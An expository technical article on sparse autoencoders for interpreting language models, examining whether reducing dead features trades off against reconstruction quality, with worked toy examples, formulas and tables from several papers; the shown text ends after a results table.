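# Dead features and reconstruction quality in sparse autoencoders: is there a trade-off, and is it the same for every model family?

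## Sparse autoencoders, reconstruction error and dead features

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a neural network that rewrites the internal activity of another neural network as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that studies how trained networks compute their outputs, use SAEs to break a language model's activity into parts that a person can examine one at a time. The dictionary entries are called features. After training, there are often some features that don't activate on any input in a large sample of text, and these are called dead. An SAE also never reproduces the original activity exactly, and the difference is its reconstruction error. Published results differ on how dead features and reconstruction error are related, including whether lowering the error leaves more features dead.

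### Why researchers decompose activations

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each layer, it computes a list of numbers for each token, called the activation vector. Interpreting this vector one neuron at a time mostly fails because many neurons respond to unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) describes a neuron in a one-layer language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. The paper's explanation is the superposition hypothesis, which holds that a network can represent more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own combination of neurons. This would work because most concepts are absent from most tokens.

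If that is right, an activation vector $x$ should be close to a sum of a few directions:

$$x \approx b + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i$$

Here $d_i$ is the direction of feature $i$ (a vector of length 1), $f_i(x)$ is how strongly the feature fires on this token, and $b$ is a constant offset. The dictionary holds more directions than the vector has dimensions, so many sums would reproduce the same $x$. Requiring that only a few $f_i$ are nonzero narrows the choice. Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 features on a layer of 512 neurons.

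### One vector through a small SAE

An SAE computes the sum in three steps. An encoder gives every feature a score, its pre-activation. A sparsity rule $S$ sets most of the scores to zero. A decoder adds up the directions of the features that remain:

$$z = W_{\text{enc}}(x - b) + b_{\text{enc}}, \qquad f = S(z), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\, f + b$$

The columns of $W_{\text{dec}}$ are the directions $d_i$. Training adjusts all the weights and biases to reduce the squared error $\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2$. Some designs add further terms to this error.

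Suppose a sparse autoencoder has a dictionary of six features and receives the three-dimensional vector $x = (3,\ 0.5,\ 2)$. All biases are zero, and the encoder scores each feature by the dot product of its direction with $x$. The sparsity rule keeps the two largest scores ($k = 2$).

| Feature | Direction | Pre-activation | Activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0, 0) | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | (0, 1, 0) | 0.5 | 0 |
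| 3 | (0, 0, 1) | 2 | 2 |
| 4 | (0, 0.6, 0.8) | 1.9 | 0 |
| 5 | (0, 0.8, −0.6) | −0.8 | 0 |
| 6 | (−1, 0, 0) | −3 | 0 |

The decoder returns $3 d_1 + 2 d_3 = (3, 0, 2)$. The residual (the input minus the reconstruction) is $(0, 0.5, 0)$, so the squared error is 0.25.

Features 3 and 4 point in similar directions, so an encoder this simple would count their common part twice if the rule kept both, and the squared error would rise to 2.72. Bricken and colleagues found that in trained encoders, the encoder vectors of similar features tilt away from each other, which reduces this double counting.

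### Four sparsity rules

The L1 penalty is the oldest rule in common use. The SAE passes the scores through a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, and the loss includes a term $\lambda \sum_i f_i$ that grows with the total activation. The penalty also lowers activations that were correct, which is called shrinkage. With $\lambda = 0.4$, the best value for feature 1 in the toy example falls from 3 to 2.8.

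Top-K, the rule in the table, drops the penalty and keeps the $k$ largest scores on each token. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) brought Top-K to language models and used it to train a dictionary of 16 million features on GPT-4.

*BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Leask and Nanda, 2024) introduced BatchTopK, which keeps the $B \times k$ largest scores across a batch of $B$ tokens, so a simple token can use fewer than $k$ features and a complicated one more. One SAE in the paper activated a single feature on some tokens and more than 80 on others. After training, a fixed global threshold replaces the batch rule, so the activations for one input do not depend on the rest of its batch (*Understanding AI from the Inside*, 2026).

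JumpReLU gives each feature its own learned threshold $\theta_i$, keeps the score $z_i$ unchanged if it is above that threshold, and otherwise sets it to zero: $f_i = z_i\, H(z_i - \theta_i)$, where $H$ is 1 for positive arguments and 0 for negative ones. The loss directly penalises the number of active features. Because that number changes in jumps, it gives the thresholds no ordinary gradient. In *Jumping Ahead*, Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) estimate a gradient from the scores that fall in a narrow window around each threshold.

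### Measuring sparsity and reconstruction

The usual measure of sparsity is L0, the average number of features active per token. Over $N$ tokens,

$$L_0 = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{t=1}^{N} \#\{\, i : f_i(x_t) > 0 \,\}$$

Top-K fixes L0 in advance at $k$. With an L1 penalty or JumpReLU, the experimenter has to tune $\lambda$ until L0 is near the target.

Three measures of reconstruction recur in the literature. Mean squared error (MSE) averages the training error over tokens:

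$$\text{MSE} = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{t=1}^{N} \lVert x_t - \hat{x}_t \rVert^2$$

Its size depends on the scale of the activations, so Gao and colleagues divide it by the error of a baseline that always predicts the mean activation. The fraction of variance explained (FVE) removes the scale in a similar way. Baker and Li (2025), in *Analysis of Variational Sparse Autoencoders*, compute it as

$$\text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\sum_j \text{Var}(x_j - \hat{x}_j)}{\sum_j \text{Var}(x_j)}$$

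where $j$ runs over the dimensions of the vector and each variance is over the tokens of an evaluation batch. A perfect reconstruction has an FVE of 1, and predicting the mean every time gives 0. In this form, an error that is the same on every token leaves FVE unchanged, although it raises MSE.

The fraction of loss recovered concerns what the language model can still do with the reconstruction. The experimenter puts $\hat{x}$ in place of $x$, lets the model finish its computation, and records its loss at predicting the next token, $L_{\text{SAE}}$. Two reference runs supply the scale, one with the original activation ($L_{\text{orig}}$) and one with the activation set to zero ($L_{\text{zero}}$):

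$$\text{fraction of loss recovered} = \frac{L_{\text{zero}} - L_{\text{SAE}}}{L_{\text{zero}} - L_{\text{orig}}}$$

This score makes the SAE look better than it is, because zeroing the residual stream (the running sum that carries information between a model's layers) hurts the model so much that even a poor reconstruction undoes most of the damage. Gao and colleagues' largest SAE scored 98.2%, but with that SAE inserted, GPT-4 predicted text only as well as a model trained with about 10% of GPT-4's compute.

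### How a feature dies and why it stays dead

A dead feature is one that fires on no input in a stated sample or window of tokens. SAEs with the same sparsity can have different numbers of dead features. In the toy SAE, which has six features, L0 is 2 if the same two features fire on every token, leaving four dead, but it is also 2 if different pairs fire on different tokens and all six are used.

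Simon, Adams and Zou (2026), in *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders*, distinguish two ways a feature can die. Its pre-activation can be negative on every input, so that the ReLU always sets it to zero, or it can have positive pre-activations that never rank among the $k$ largest. In the vector above, feature 6 is inactive for the first reason and feature 4 for the second. One token is not enough to count either as dead, because a working feature is also inactive on nearly all tokens.

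Silence on every token matters because of how training works. Gradient descent changes each weight in proportion to its effect on the loss. For feature $i$, with encoder vector $w_i$, the gradients of the squared error on one token are

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial d_i} = -2 f_i\,(x - \hat{x}), \qquad \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial w_i} = -2\,\big[d_i \cdot (x - \hat{x})\big]\, \frac{\partial f_i}{\partial z_i}\,(x - b)$$

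If the sparsity rule has set the feature to zero, then $f_i = 0$. A small change in the score would not bring the feature back, so $\partial f_i / \partial z_i = 0$ as well. The reconstruction loss therefore gives zero gradient to both the feature's encoder vector and its direction. For a dead feature this is true on every token, so the loss never updates either one. The feature can still revive by accident, when training shrinks the features that outrank it or shifts the shared bias $b$.

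The losses can be large. Gao and colleagues found up to 90% of features dead when they took no countermeasures.

### Remedies

Dead features get no gradient from the ordinary training loss, so the standard remedies all adjust them in some other way, to capture the part of the activations that the live features fail to reconstruct.

Resampling starts dead features afresh. In the version of Bricken and colleagues, the procedure runs at training steps 25,000, 50,000, 75,000 and 100,000:

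1. Find the features that have not fired in the previous 12,500 steps, which at their batch size is about 100 million activation vectors.
2. Compute the SAE's loss on a random 819,200 inputs, and give each input a chance of selection proportional to the square of its loss.
3. For each dead feature, draw one input by these odds, scale it to length 1 and make it the feature's new direction.
4. Point the feature's encoder vector the same way, at a fifth of the average length for live features, and set its encoder bias to zero.
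5. Clear the optimiser's stored statistics for every weight it has changed.

The short encoder vector makes the new feature fire weakly at first, so it disturbs the other features only slightly. The loss still spikes after each round of resampling, and resampling too often makes training diverge.

Ghost gradients, which Adam Jermyn and Adly Templeton introduced in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), instead act on dead features at every training step. The SAE runs a second forward pass using only the dead features, defined as those that have not activated for 2 million tokens. An exponential function replaces the ReLU in this pass, so every dead feature has a positive output and a usable gradient. The method scales the combined output to half the length of the reconstruction residual and computes the squared error between the two. It then rescales that error to the size of the main loss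 and adds it to that loss. Jermyn and Templeton reported very few dead features, often none, at roughly double the compute. Anthropic later added a note that its views on the method had changed. A later training recipe on the Transformer Circuits Thread, where Anthropic's interpretability team publishes, uses neither ghost gradients nor resampling because fewer than 1% of features are dead when training ends. That recipe gradually raises the sparsity penalty from zero over the first 5% of training.

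AuxK, from Gao and colleagues, is the usual companion of Top-K. It too asks the dead features to reconstruct the residual $e = x - \hat{x}$, but it needs no exponential. Among the features that have been silent for a set number of tokens, typically 10 million, it takes the $k_{\text{aux}}$ with the largest pre-activations, typically 512, and decodes them on their own to give $\hat{e}$. The loss becomes

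$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \alpha\, \lVert e - \hat{e} \rVert^2, \qquad \alpha = \tfrac{1}{32}$$

Baker and Li hold $e$ fixed when they compute the gradient of the added term, so the term trains only the dead features. If feature 4 of the toy dictionary were dead, the auxiliary gradient would turn $d_4$ towards the second axis, because the residual is $(0, 0.5, 0)$. AuxK increases training compute by about 10%. Gao and colleagues combined it with an encoder that starts as the transpose of the decoder, and 7% of the features in their 16-million-feature SAE were dead.

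### Frontiers, familiar and otherwise

One SAE dominates another if it is at least as good on both dead fraction and FVE, and better on at least one. The frontier is the set of attainable results that no other attainable result dominates. In an invented example, SAE A has 5% of its features dead and an FVE of 0.80, B has 30% dead and 0.90, and C has 40% dead and 0.88. B dominates C, but neither A nor B dominates the other, so both lie on the frontier of these three. They may not lie on the frontier of everything attainable, because a better recipe might combine A's dead fraction with B's FVE.

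SAE papers usually plot the frontier between sparsity and reconstruction, with L0 on one axis and an error measure on the other. A trade-off on that plot is almost mathematically necessary. Allowing each token one more feature cannot raise the lowest attainable error, because the extra feature can stay at zero. Researchers try to improve this frontier with new architectures, but Gao and colleagues warn that it degenerates in the limit, where an infinitely wide dictionary could reconstruct every vector perfectly with one feature per token and reveal no structure.

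This frontier relates reconstruction error to liveness, the share of the dictionary in use, instead of sparsity. The argument that a trade-off is necessary does not carry over. Suppose a dead feature in an SAE is given any other direction. If the encoder always chose the best $k$ features for each token, the error could not rise, because every earlier choice would still be available. With ideal encoding, then, a live dictionary does not worsen reconstruction, so any trade-off has to come from imperfect encoders and the way training shapes them. Such a trade-off is possible. If feature 4 in the toy example had scored 2.1 instead of 1.9, it would have displaced feature 3, and the squared error would have risen from 0.25 to 0.68.

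At a given sparsity, do SAEs that reconstruct better have more dead features, and does the same frontier hold for every model family? Improving reconstruction may leave more features dead. Baker and Li report this pattern across nine training configurations, counting a feature as near-dead if it fires far less often than it would if all features were used equally. Dead features may instead worsen reconstruction by wasting capacity. This fits the finding in *Size Doesn't Matter* (2026) that, without an auxiliary loss, scoring features by cosine similarity with a separate adjustment for each feature reduced the dead fraction and raised FVE at every layer tested. Simon and colleagues' work suggests that much of the variation in both dead features and reconstruction comes from the source network, whose activations can have a mean so large that many features are dead before SAE training begins.

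## The view that better reconstruction costs live features

Most of the evidence for a trade-off comes from Baker and Li's nine training configurations and from an SAE designed to keep more features alive, introduced in *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders* (Chaudhry, Yano and Monod, 2026). This SAE reconstructed worse than Top-K in every comparison on a real language model. Both papers study a penalty on squared activations, and the arithmetic of that penalty may explain part of both results.

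### Nine training configurations

Baker and Li's main subject is the variational SAE. In this design, the encoder gives each feature a mean and a variance, draws the feature's score at random from that distribution, and pays a penalty when the distribution strays from a standard Gaussian. Baker and Li hypothesised that the noise would push the dictionary towards more general features. Public implementations, however, fix the variance at 1 by default, and in that case the encoder never samples. The penalty then reduces to

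$$\tfrac{1}{2} \sum_i \mu_i^2$$

where $\mu_i$ is the mean for feature $i$. A fixed-variance variational SAE is therefore a Top-K SAE with an L2 penalty, which charges for the square of each activation. The evidence on liveness comes from these noise-free SAEs.

The SAEs are trained on activations from GELU-1L, a one-layer language model with 512-dimensional activation vectors. Each SAE has 2,048 features, keeps $k = 256$ of them per token and trains for 10,000 steps. Training uses AuxK, which treats a feature as dead after only 1,000 tokens without being selected.

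If a Top-K SAE of this size used all its features equally, it would select each one on $k/d = 256/2{,}048$, or 12.5%, of tokens. Using a sample of one million tokens, Baker and Li count near-dead features at two thresholds: a tenth of that rate (1.25% of tokens) and half of it (6.25%). They accept a difference in liveness only if it has the same direction at both thresholds.

An arm is one training configuration, which they ran with up to 13 random seeds. To compare two full arms on a metric, they:

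1. take the difference between the two means;
2. mix the values of both arms together, split them at random into two new groups of equal size and take the difference again, four million times over;
3. report the share of shuffles in which the difference is at least as large as the real one.

Thirteen seeds per arm is the smallest number at which the difference between two arms that don't overlap passes five standard deviations, the threshold that Baker and Li wanted to reach. There are 10.4 million ways to split 26 values into two groups of 13, and in that case only two of them are as extreme as the real split. The standard deviation of FVE across seeds within an arm is only about 0.001, so each arm's mean is precise.

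Nine fixed-variance arms had at least six seeds each. Across these nine, the arms with higher mean FVE have more near-dead features. Spearman's rank correlation is +0.90 at one threshold (p = 0.0009) and +0.78 at the other (p = 0.013). With nine arms and no ties, the formula is

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{\sum \delta^2}{120}$$

where $\delta$ is the difference between an arm's rank on FVE and its rank on the near-dead fraction. A correlation of +0.90 means that the squared differences add up to 12. They would add up to 240 if the two orders were exact opposites.

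Baker and Li give this finding one sentence and call it exploratory, their label for comparisons they designed after seeing earlier results. That caution seems right, because the correlation rests on only nine points, although thirteen seeds make each one precise. The p-values also treat the arms as independent, even though many of the study's fixed-variance arms differ by a single implementation detail. And because the correlation pools different designs, it doesn't show whether the pattern holds within any one of them.

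### What an L2 penalty does to usage

Two of Baker and Li's experimental conditions show how large the differences can be. The plain Top-K SAE has an FVE of 0.900, but 75.4% of its features are used at less than a tenth of the uniform rate. With the L2 penalty, FVE is 0.846, almost no features are below a tenth of the uniform rate, and 18.4% are below half of it. The penalty increases unexplained variance by about half, from 10.0% to 15.4%, while bringing most of the dictionary into regular use.

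The plain SAE's figure hardly depends on the threshold because most of its features are rarely used and the rest are heavily used. Few of the rarely used features are strictly dead, since 99.3% of all features fire at least once in the million tokens.

The 1,544 near-dead features fill at most about 19 of the 256 places on an average token. If the SAE fills every place, the other 504 features take the rest, and each fires on nearly half of all tokens on average. They are therefore very different from rare features with one narrow meaning each. Their number is also close to the activation vector's 512 dimensions, so they may act more like an ordinary set of coordinates than a sparse dictionary. A $k$ of 256 is large for vectors of this size, and Baker and Li tested no other sparsity level, so the pattern could be weaker or absent at $k = 32$.

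Why would an L2 penalty even out usage? Baker and Li do some arithmetic that suggests an answer. Suppose the activation has a component of size $c$ in some direction. One feature that carries all of it costs $c^2$. If two features with the same direction carry half each, the cost is

$$2 \left(\frac{c}{2}\right)^2 = \frac{c^2}{2}$$

With $n$ such features it falls to $c^2/n$. An L1 penalty gives no such discount, because $c/2 + c/2$ is still $c$.

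The first component of the toy vector $(3,\ 0.5,\ 2)$, which is 3, can serve as an example. Its loss is the squared error plus half the sum of the squared activations, as in Baker and Li's penalised arm. The activations below minimise this loss.

| | Activations | Squared error | Penalty | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One feature, no penalty | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| One feature, L2 penalty | 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
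| Two identical features, L2 penalty | 1.2 and 1.2 | 0.36 | 1.44 | 1.80 |

The penalty worsens the fit in both lower rows, but less so when a second feature helps. The loss therefore favors using a second feature only when it includes the penalty.

Baker and Li use the arithmetic to argue that the penalty doesn't favour general features. Extending it to liveness is an inference, and it assumes that the second feature would otherwise have been nearly idle. If two busy features share a component, usage is no more even than before. There also has to be room for the extra copy, since each one takes one of the $k$ places on that token. There probably is room with 256 places, but a smaller $k$ would leave less.

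If the inference is correct, the penalty worsens reconstruction by holding activations down, not by keeping more features live. It separately spreads activations over more features, and another way of doing that might avoid most of the loss in reconstruction quality.

The penalty also can't revive a feature that never fires, because the gradient of $f_i^2$ is zero when $f_i$ is zero. This fits a case in Baker and Li's appendix, where they trained a variational SAE on Pythia-70M, a small open language model, with the penalty on and AuxK off. Only 1,474 of its 8,192 features were live. This is a single checkpoint, but it suggests that the penalty needs to be combined with something like AuxK, which was on in their main experiments.

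### The adaptive elastic net SAE

Chaudhry and colleagues approach the problem from the theory of sparse regression. For a fixed dictionary $D$, the ideal code under an L1 penalty is the set of activations that minimises

$$\tfrac{1}{2} \lVert x - D f \rVert^2 + \lambda_1 \sum_i f_i$$

Statisticians call this problem the LASSO and solve it by iteration. An SAE's encoder has to guess the answer in a single pass.

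Chaudhry and colleagues argue that the guess goes wrong when features have similar directions. The L1 penalty is then about the same however two such features divide a component between them, so a tiny change in $x$ can move the whole activation from one to the other. A linear layer followed by a ReLU cannot reproduce such jumps. On their account, training pushes the pre-activations of some of these unstable features below zero, where the features no longer receive a gradient, which they call feature starvation.

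An L2 term breaks the tie because an even split is now the cheapest, and the ideal code then changes gradually as $x$ changes. The paper contains a proof that if two inputs are a distance $\delta$ apart, their ideal codes are at most

$$\frac{\delta}{2\sqrt{2\lambda_2}}$$

apart, where $\lambda_2$ is the strength of the L2 term. The bound is loose in practice. At $\lambda_2 = 10^{-4}$, the value in the paper's largest experiment, the code can still move 35 times as far as the input. The proof also concerns the ideal code, and a trained encoder may produce a different one.

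The combination of L1 and L2 penalties is known as the elastic net. Chaudhry and colleagues add a separate L1 weight for each feature, which gives the adaptive elastic net SAE (AEN-SAE). Its activations come from an ordinary ReLU encoder, with no Top-K step. Training works as follows:

1. After each batch, update a running average $\bar{h}_i$ of every feature's activation. The average changes slowly, keeping 99.9% or 99.99% of its old value each time.
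2. Take the most active features, for example the top 5%, and average their $\bar{h}_i$ to get a reference level $\bar{h}_{\text{ref}}$.
3. Give each feature the weight $w_i = (\bar{h}_{\text{ref}} / \bar{h}_i)^{\gamma}$, with $\gamma$ at 0.5 or 1, and clip the result to between 0.01 and 10.
4. Minimise the loss

$$\mathcal{L} = \tfrac{1}{2} \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda_1 \sum_i w_i f_i + \lambda_2 \lVert f \rVert^2$$

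5. Hold all the weights at 1 for the first 4,000 steps, then phase in the real ones. In the experiments on Pythia-70M this takes another 2,000 steps.

The experimenter tunes $\lambda_1$ to reach the desired L0. The method adds less than 0.1% to the compute of a Top-K SAE.

It is less clear why the AEN-SAE would keep features alive. Chaudhry and colleagues credit the weights, which they say penalise more active features more heavily and so leave room for less active ones. But the formula in step 3 gives less active features the larger penalty. With $\gamma = 0.5$, a feature whose average activation is a hundredth of the reference level gets a weight of 10, and a feature at four times the reference level gets 0.5. The method therefore needs step 5, because a feature that started badly would otherwise get a high weight and never recover.

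The L2 term seems a more likely cause, for the same reason as in Baker and Li's penalised arm, and the paper's other baselines give this some support. The adaptive LASSO, which has the weights but no L2 term, collapsed in a large share of runs on Pythia-70M. The plain elastic net, which has the L2 term but no weights, produced dense codes with more than 200 active features per token. These results would be expected if the L2 term spreads activation over many features and the weights then reduce the number that are active.

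### Results against Top-K

Chaudhry and colleagues compared the AEN-SAE with Top-K on two language models. They trained dictionaries of 4,096 features for Pythia-70M on about 205 million tokens, with three seeds. For Llama 3.1 8B, which is about a hundred times larger, they trained dictionaries of 131,072 features on about 400 million tokens. They count a feature as dead if it does not fire in a window of 10,000 training steps. Coherence in the table is the highest cosine similarity between the directions of any two features.

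| Source network and target L0 | Dead, Top-K | Dead, AEN-SAE | FVE, Top-K | FVE, AEN-SAE | Coherence, Top-K | Coherence, AEN-SAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M, 16 | 2.3% | 6.6% | 0.680 | 0.632 | 0.986 | 0.936 |
| Pythia-70M, 32 | 13.9% | 1.3% | 0.760 | 0.719 | 0.989 | 0.963 |
| Pythia-70M, 128 | 12.0% | 3.1% | 0.904 | 0.854 | – | – |
| Llama 3.1 8B, 32 | 88.0% | 55.4% | 0.505 | 0.199 | 1.000 | 0.585 |
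| Llama 3.1 8B, 64 | 80.2% | 45.0% | 0.580 | 0.400 | 1.000 | 0.862 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, 128 | 80.3% | 39.3% | 0.656 | 0.469 | 1.000 | 0.989 |

In five of the six rows, the AEN-SAE has fewer dead features but a lower FVE, so neither method is better on both measures. The contrast is most striking on Llama at an L0 near 128, where the AEN-SAE has roughly 80,000 live features to Top-K's 26,000 but explains much less of the variance. Differences in sparsity don't account for the lower FVE, because the AEN-SAE's actual L0 was above Top-K's in three of those five rows and less than 2% below it in the other two, the rows with a target of 128.

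Usage is also more even among the AEN-SAE's live features than among Top-K's. The Gini coefficient measures this on a scale from 0, when all features fire equally often, to nearly 1, when a few account for all the firing. On Pythia-70M at an L0 near 128, the only setting for which the paper reports it, the coefficient is 0.903 for Top-K and 0.670 for the AEN-SAE. The most active tenth of features account for 86% of all firing in Top-K and 48% in the AEN-SAE. Baker and Li's plain Top-K SAE similarly combines good reconstruction with uneven usage, although they used a different network, dictionary size and measure of liveness.

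Chaudhry and colleagues interpret the coherence figures as a sign that Top-K reconstructs well by relying on a few nearly identical features. The highest coherence is weak evidence for that, because it describes only one pair among more than eight million in the Pythia dictionary. The 90th percentile describes the whole dictionary better. It is lower for Top-K than for the AEN-SAE on Pythia-70M at an L0 near 32 (0.329 versus 0.628), but higher on Llama at an L0 near 128 (0.438 versus 0.218). Their tables mark the higher value as better for Pythia and the lower value as better for Llama, so the AEN-SAE is marked as better in both cases.

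The Pythia figure may also help explain how an SAE can have more live features but a lower FVE. If an L2 penalty favours features that share a direction, a penalised dictionary would probably contain many features with close neighbours. A live feature that nearly duplicates another adds little to the reconstruction, so the number of live features could rise without improving FVE. The Llama result doesn't fit this explanation.

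### How consistent is the trade-off?

Chaudhry and colleagues describe their results differently across the paper. In the abstract, they write that AEN-SAEs reduce feature starvation while "maintaining competitive reconstruction abilities", and don't mention a trade-off. In the main text they call the trade-off on Pythia-70M clear, and in the appendix they call it consistent. "Competitive" is generous for Llama, where the AEN-SAE's FVE at an L0 near 32 is less than half of Top-K's. "Consistent" is also too strong, because there are exceptions in both directions.

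At an L0 near 16 on Pythia-70M, Top-K has both fewer dead features and a higher FVE. At an L0 near 32 on the same model, the three AEN-SAE seeds vary widely in FVE, from 0.696 to 0.759, but all have 1.3% or 1.4% of their features dead. The best seed therefore almost matches Top-K's FVE of 0.760 with about a tenth as many dead features. One seed is weak evidence, but it's hard to reconcile with the view that an SAE must give up several points of FVE to keep its features alive.

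The exception in the other direction comes from synthetic data. Chaudhry and colleagues built a dictionary of 1,024 directions in 256 dimensions, each a mixture of its own random direction and one that all of them share. Every data point is a sum of 16 of these directions. When the shared part is large, so that all the directions are similar, the AEN-SAE does better on both measures:

| L0 | Dead, Top-K | Dead, AEN-SAE | FVE, Top-K | FVE, AEN-SAE |
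|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 97.7% | 40.9% | 0.470 | 0.507 |
| 32 | 96.5% | 41.0% | 0.547 | 0.665 |

With no shared part, the AEN-SAE has no dead features and a slightly lower FVE than Top-K. So even in this controlled setting, the method that keeps more features alive is a little less accurate on an easy dictionary and somewhat more accurate on a hard one. When more than 95% of a dictionary is dead, the lost capacity probably reduces accuracy more than the penalty does.

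A more serious problem is that Chaudhry and colleagues trained Top-K without AuxK. They did so to keep the compute equal and to see whether the AEN-SAE worked without such aids. This is a reasonable test of their method, but it is less useful as a test for a trade-off because it leaves out the usual remedy for dead features. A Top-K SAE with AuxK might have had few dead features at the same FVE, in which case it would dominate the AEN-SAE. A comparison in *Size Doesn't Matter* makes this plausible. With the auxiliary loss on, both encoders kept at least 99% of their features alive, and their FVE differed by no more than 0.4%.

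This objection doesn't apply to Baker and Li's result, because their plain Top-K SAE was trained with AuxK and three quarters of its features were still near-dead. A feature that fires once in every 200 tokens is below both of their near-dead thresholds, but AuxK does nothing for it because it isn't silent. There may therefore be little or no trade-off between reconstruction and strictly dead features, but still one between reconstruction and even usage. The latter would not be surprising, because some concepts are far more common in text than others, and an SAE that had to use every feature equally often would represent them badly.

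### Traces in other papers

Other recent papers offer only weak evidence of the same pattern. *Beyond SAEs* (2026) reports results for Top-K SAEs on DINOv2, a vision model, at two dictionary widths. It measures reconstruction with $R^2$, the share of variance explained.

| L0 | Dead features, one width | Dead features, other width | $R^2$, one width | $R^2$, other width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 3 | 35 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
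| 64 | 1 | 22 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| 128 | 0 | 20 | 0.97 | 0.98 |

The width with more dead features reconstructs better only at an L0 of 128, and only by 0.01, the smallest difference visible after rounding. Changing the width could also produce more dead features and better reconstruction together without any trade-off at a fixed width, because a wider dictionary has more directions to choose from and more that can go unused. At either width, a higher L0 goes with fewer dead features and an equal or higher $R^2$, so if L0 were allowed to vary, fewer dead features would appear to go with better reconstruction.

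*Aligned Training* (2026) gives a narrower example. The experiment starts from p-annealing, a training method that gradually replaces the L1 penalty with one closer to a count of active features. On Pythia-160M, with 4,096 features and three seeds, p-annealing alone left about 27% of the dictionary dead. Adding aligned training, which addresses a mismatch between encoder and decoder, brought that close to zero and raised explained variance at most sparsity levels. P-annealing alone kept a marginal lead only at the highest sparsity levels, and only in the fraction of loss recovered.

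## The view that dead features make reconstruction worse

Dead features take up memory and computation but add nothing to any reconstruction. If that is their only effect, an SAE with 10,000 features, half of them dead, should reconstruct about as well as an SAE with 5,000 live ones, and reviving the dead half should lower the error. Older remedies, such as Bricken and colleagues' resampling, rest on this assumption.

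The best evidence for this view comes from very large dictionaries and from recent experiments that kept more features alive without an auxiliary loss. In both, having fewer dead features mostly coincided with lower reconstruction error. It is harder to show that the extra live features caused the improvement.

### What lost capacity should cost

Larger dictionaries tend to lose a larger share of their features. Gao and colleagues cite Templeton and colleagues' *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024), in which only 12 million of the 34 million features in a dictionary trained at Anthropic were alive. When Gao and colleagues trained dictionaries without remedies for dead features, up to 90% of features died. They report "substantially worse MSE" in these experiments but don't quantify the difference alongside this claim.

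One of their remedies, initialising the encoder as the transpose of the decoder, might also lower the error directly. Gao and colleagues note that this initialisation would make a Top-K SAE with an infinitely wide dictionary optimal before any training, although they expect the effect to matter little at realistic sizes.

Their scaling law gives a rough idea of what the lost capacity should cost. They trained Top-K SAEs of many sizes on GPT-4 activations and fitted a formula to the normalised MSE at convergence:

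$$L(n, k) = e^{\alpha + \beta_k \ln k + \beta_n \ln n + \gamma \ln k \ln n} + e^{\zeta + \eta \ln k}$$

Here $n$ is the number of features and $k$ the number active per token. The first term shrinks as the dictionary grows. The second is an error that remains however large the dictionary is. With the fitted constants and $k = 32$, the formula becomes

$$L(n, 32) \approx 1.49\, n^{-0.163} + 0.199$$

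If dead features are only lost capacity, the live count can stand in for $n$. For a dictionary of 16 million features, the size of the one in which 7% were dead, this gives:

| Dead features | Live features | Predicted normalised MSE | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 16 million | 0.300 | – |
| 7% | 14.9 million | 0.301 | 0.4% |
| 50% | 8 million | 0.312 | 4% |
| 90% | 1.6 million | 0.345 | 15% |

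The calculation assumes that the remaining live features are as useful as the features of a smaller dictionary in which nothing died. If so, losing 90% of the dictionary makes reconstruction much worse, but losing a few percent hardly matters. Some other detail of training could easily affect reconstruction more than the difference between 2% and 10% dead features. The lost-capacity view therefore makes its clearest predictions where most of the dictionary is dead.

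### Scoring features by direction

The experiments without AuxK in *Size Doesn't Matter* are in that range. They change how the encoder scores features, and nothing in their training loss revives dead features.

A standard encoder scores a feature by the dot product of its encoder vector $w_i$ with the centred activation $\tilde{x} = x - b$. This product depends on two lengths as well as on how well the directions match:

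$$w_i \cdot \tilde{x} = \lVert w_i \rVert\, \lVert \tilde{x} \rVert \cos(\tilde{x}, w_i)$$

BatchTopK keeps the highest scores across all the tokens in a batch, which favors long activation vectors. Suppose one token's vector has length 100 and a cosine similarity of 0.2 with some feature, while another token's vector has length 30 and a similarity of 0.6 with a different feature. If both encoder vectors have length 1, the scores are 20 and 18, so if only one of the two can be kept, it is the first, even though the second is the better match.

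Most of that length is irrelevant to the language model. In many recent models, a step called RMSNorm rescales the activation vector to a standard length before it enters each later component. The paper tests this on Qwen3-8B, an open model, by swapping either the directions or the lengths of activation vectors between random pairs of tokens. At one layer, swapping the directions changed the model's output distribution 219 times as much as swapping the lengths.

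The proposed encoder keeps every $w_i$ at length 1 and learns how much of the input's length to use:

$$s_i(x) = e^{c}\, \lVert \tilde{x} \rVert^{a} \cos(\tilde{x}, w_i) + b_{\text{enc},i}$$

With $a = 0$ the length has no effect on the score, and with $a = 1$ the score is a dot product again, up to a constant factor. $c$ sets the overall scale. In the global variant, all features share one $a$ and one $c$. In the per-feature variant, each feature has its own scale and its own exponent $a_i = a_{\text{base}} + \delta_i$, with $a_{\text{base}}$ shared across features. The exponents could have reached 1 during training, which would have restored the dot product, but in the paper's main runs the global $a$ settled at 0.26 and no feature's exponent exceeded 0.5.

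The table shows the results without AuxK after 50 million training tokens. The dictionaries have 16,384 features for Qwen3-8B and 9,216 for Gemma-2-2B.

| Source network and layer | Cosine variant | Dead, standard | Dead, cosine | Change in FVE (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, 9 | Per-feature | 61.0% | 41.1% | +3.5 |
| Qwen3-8B, 18 | Per-feature | 82.8% | 72.4% | +1.6 |
| Qwen3-8B, 27 | Per-feature | 78.3% | 28.1% | +7.6 |
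| Gemma-2-2B, 7 | Global | 54.2% | 0.1% | +3.9 |
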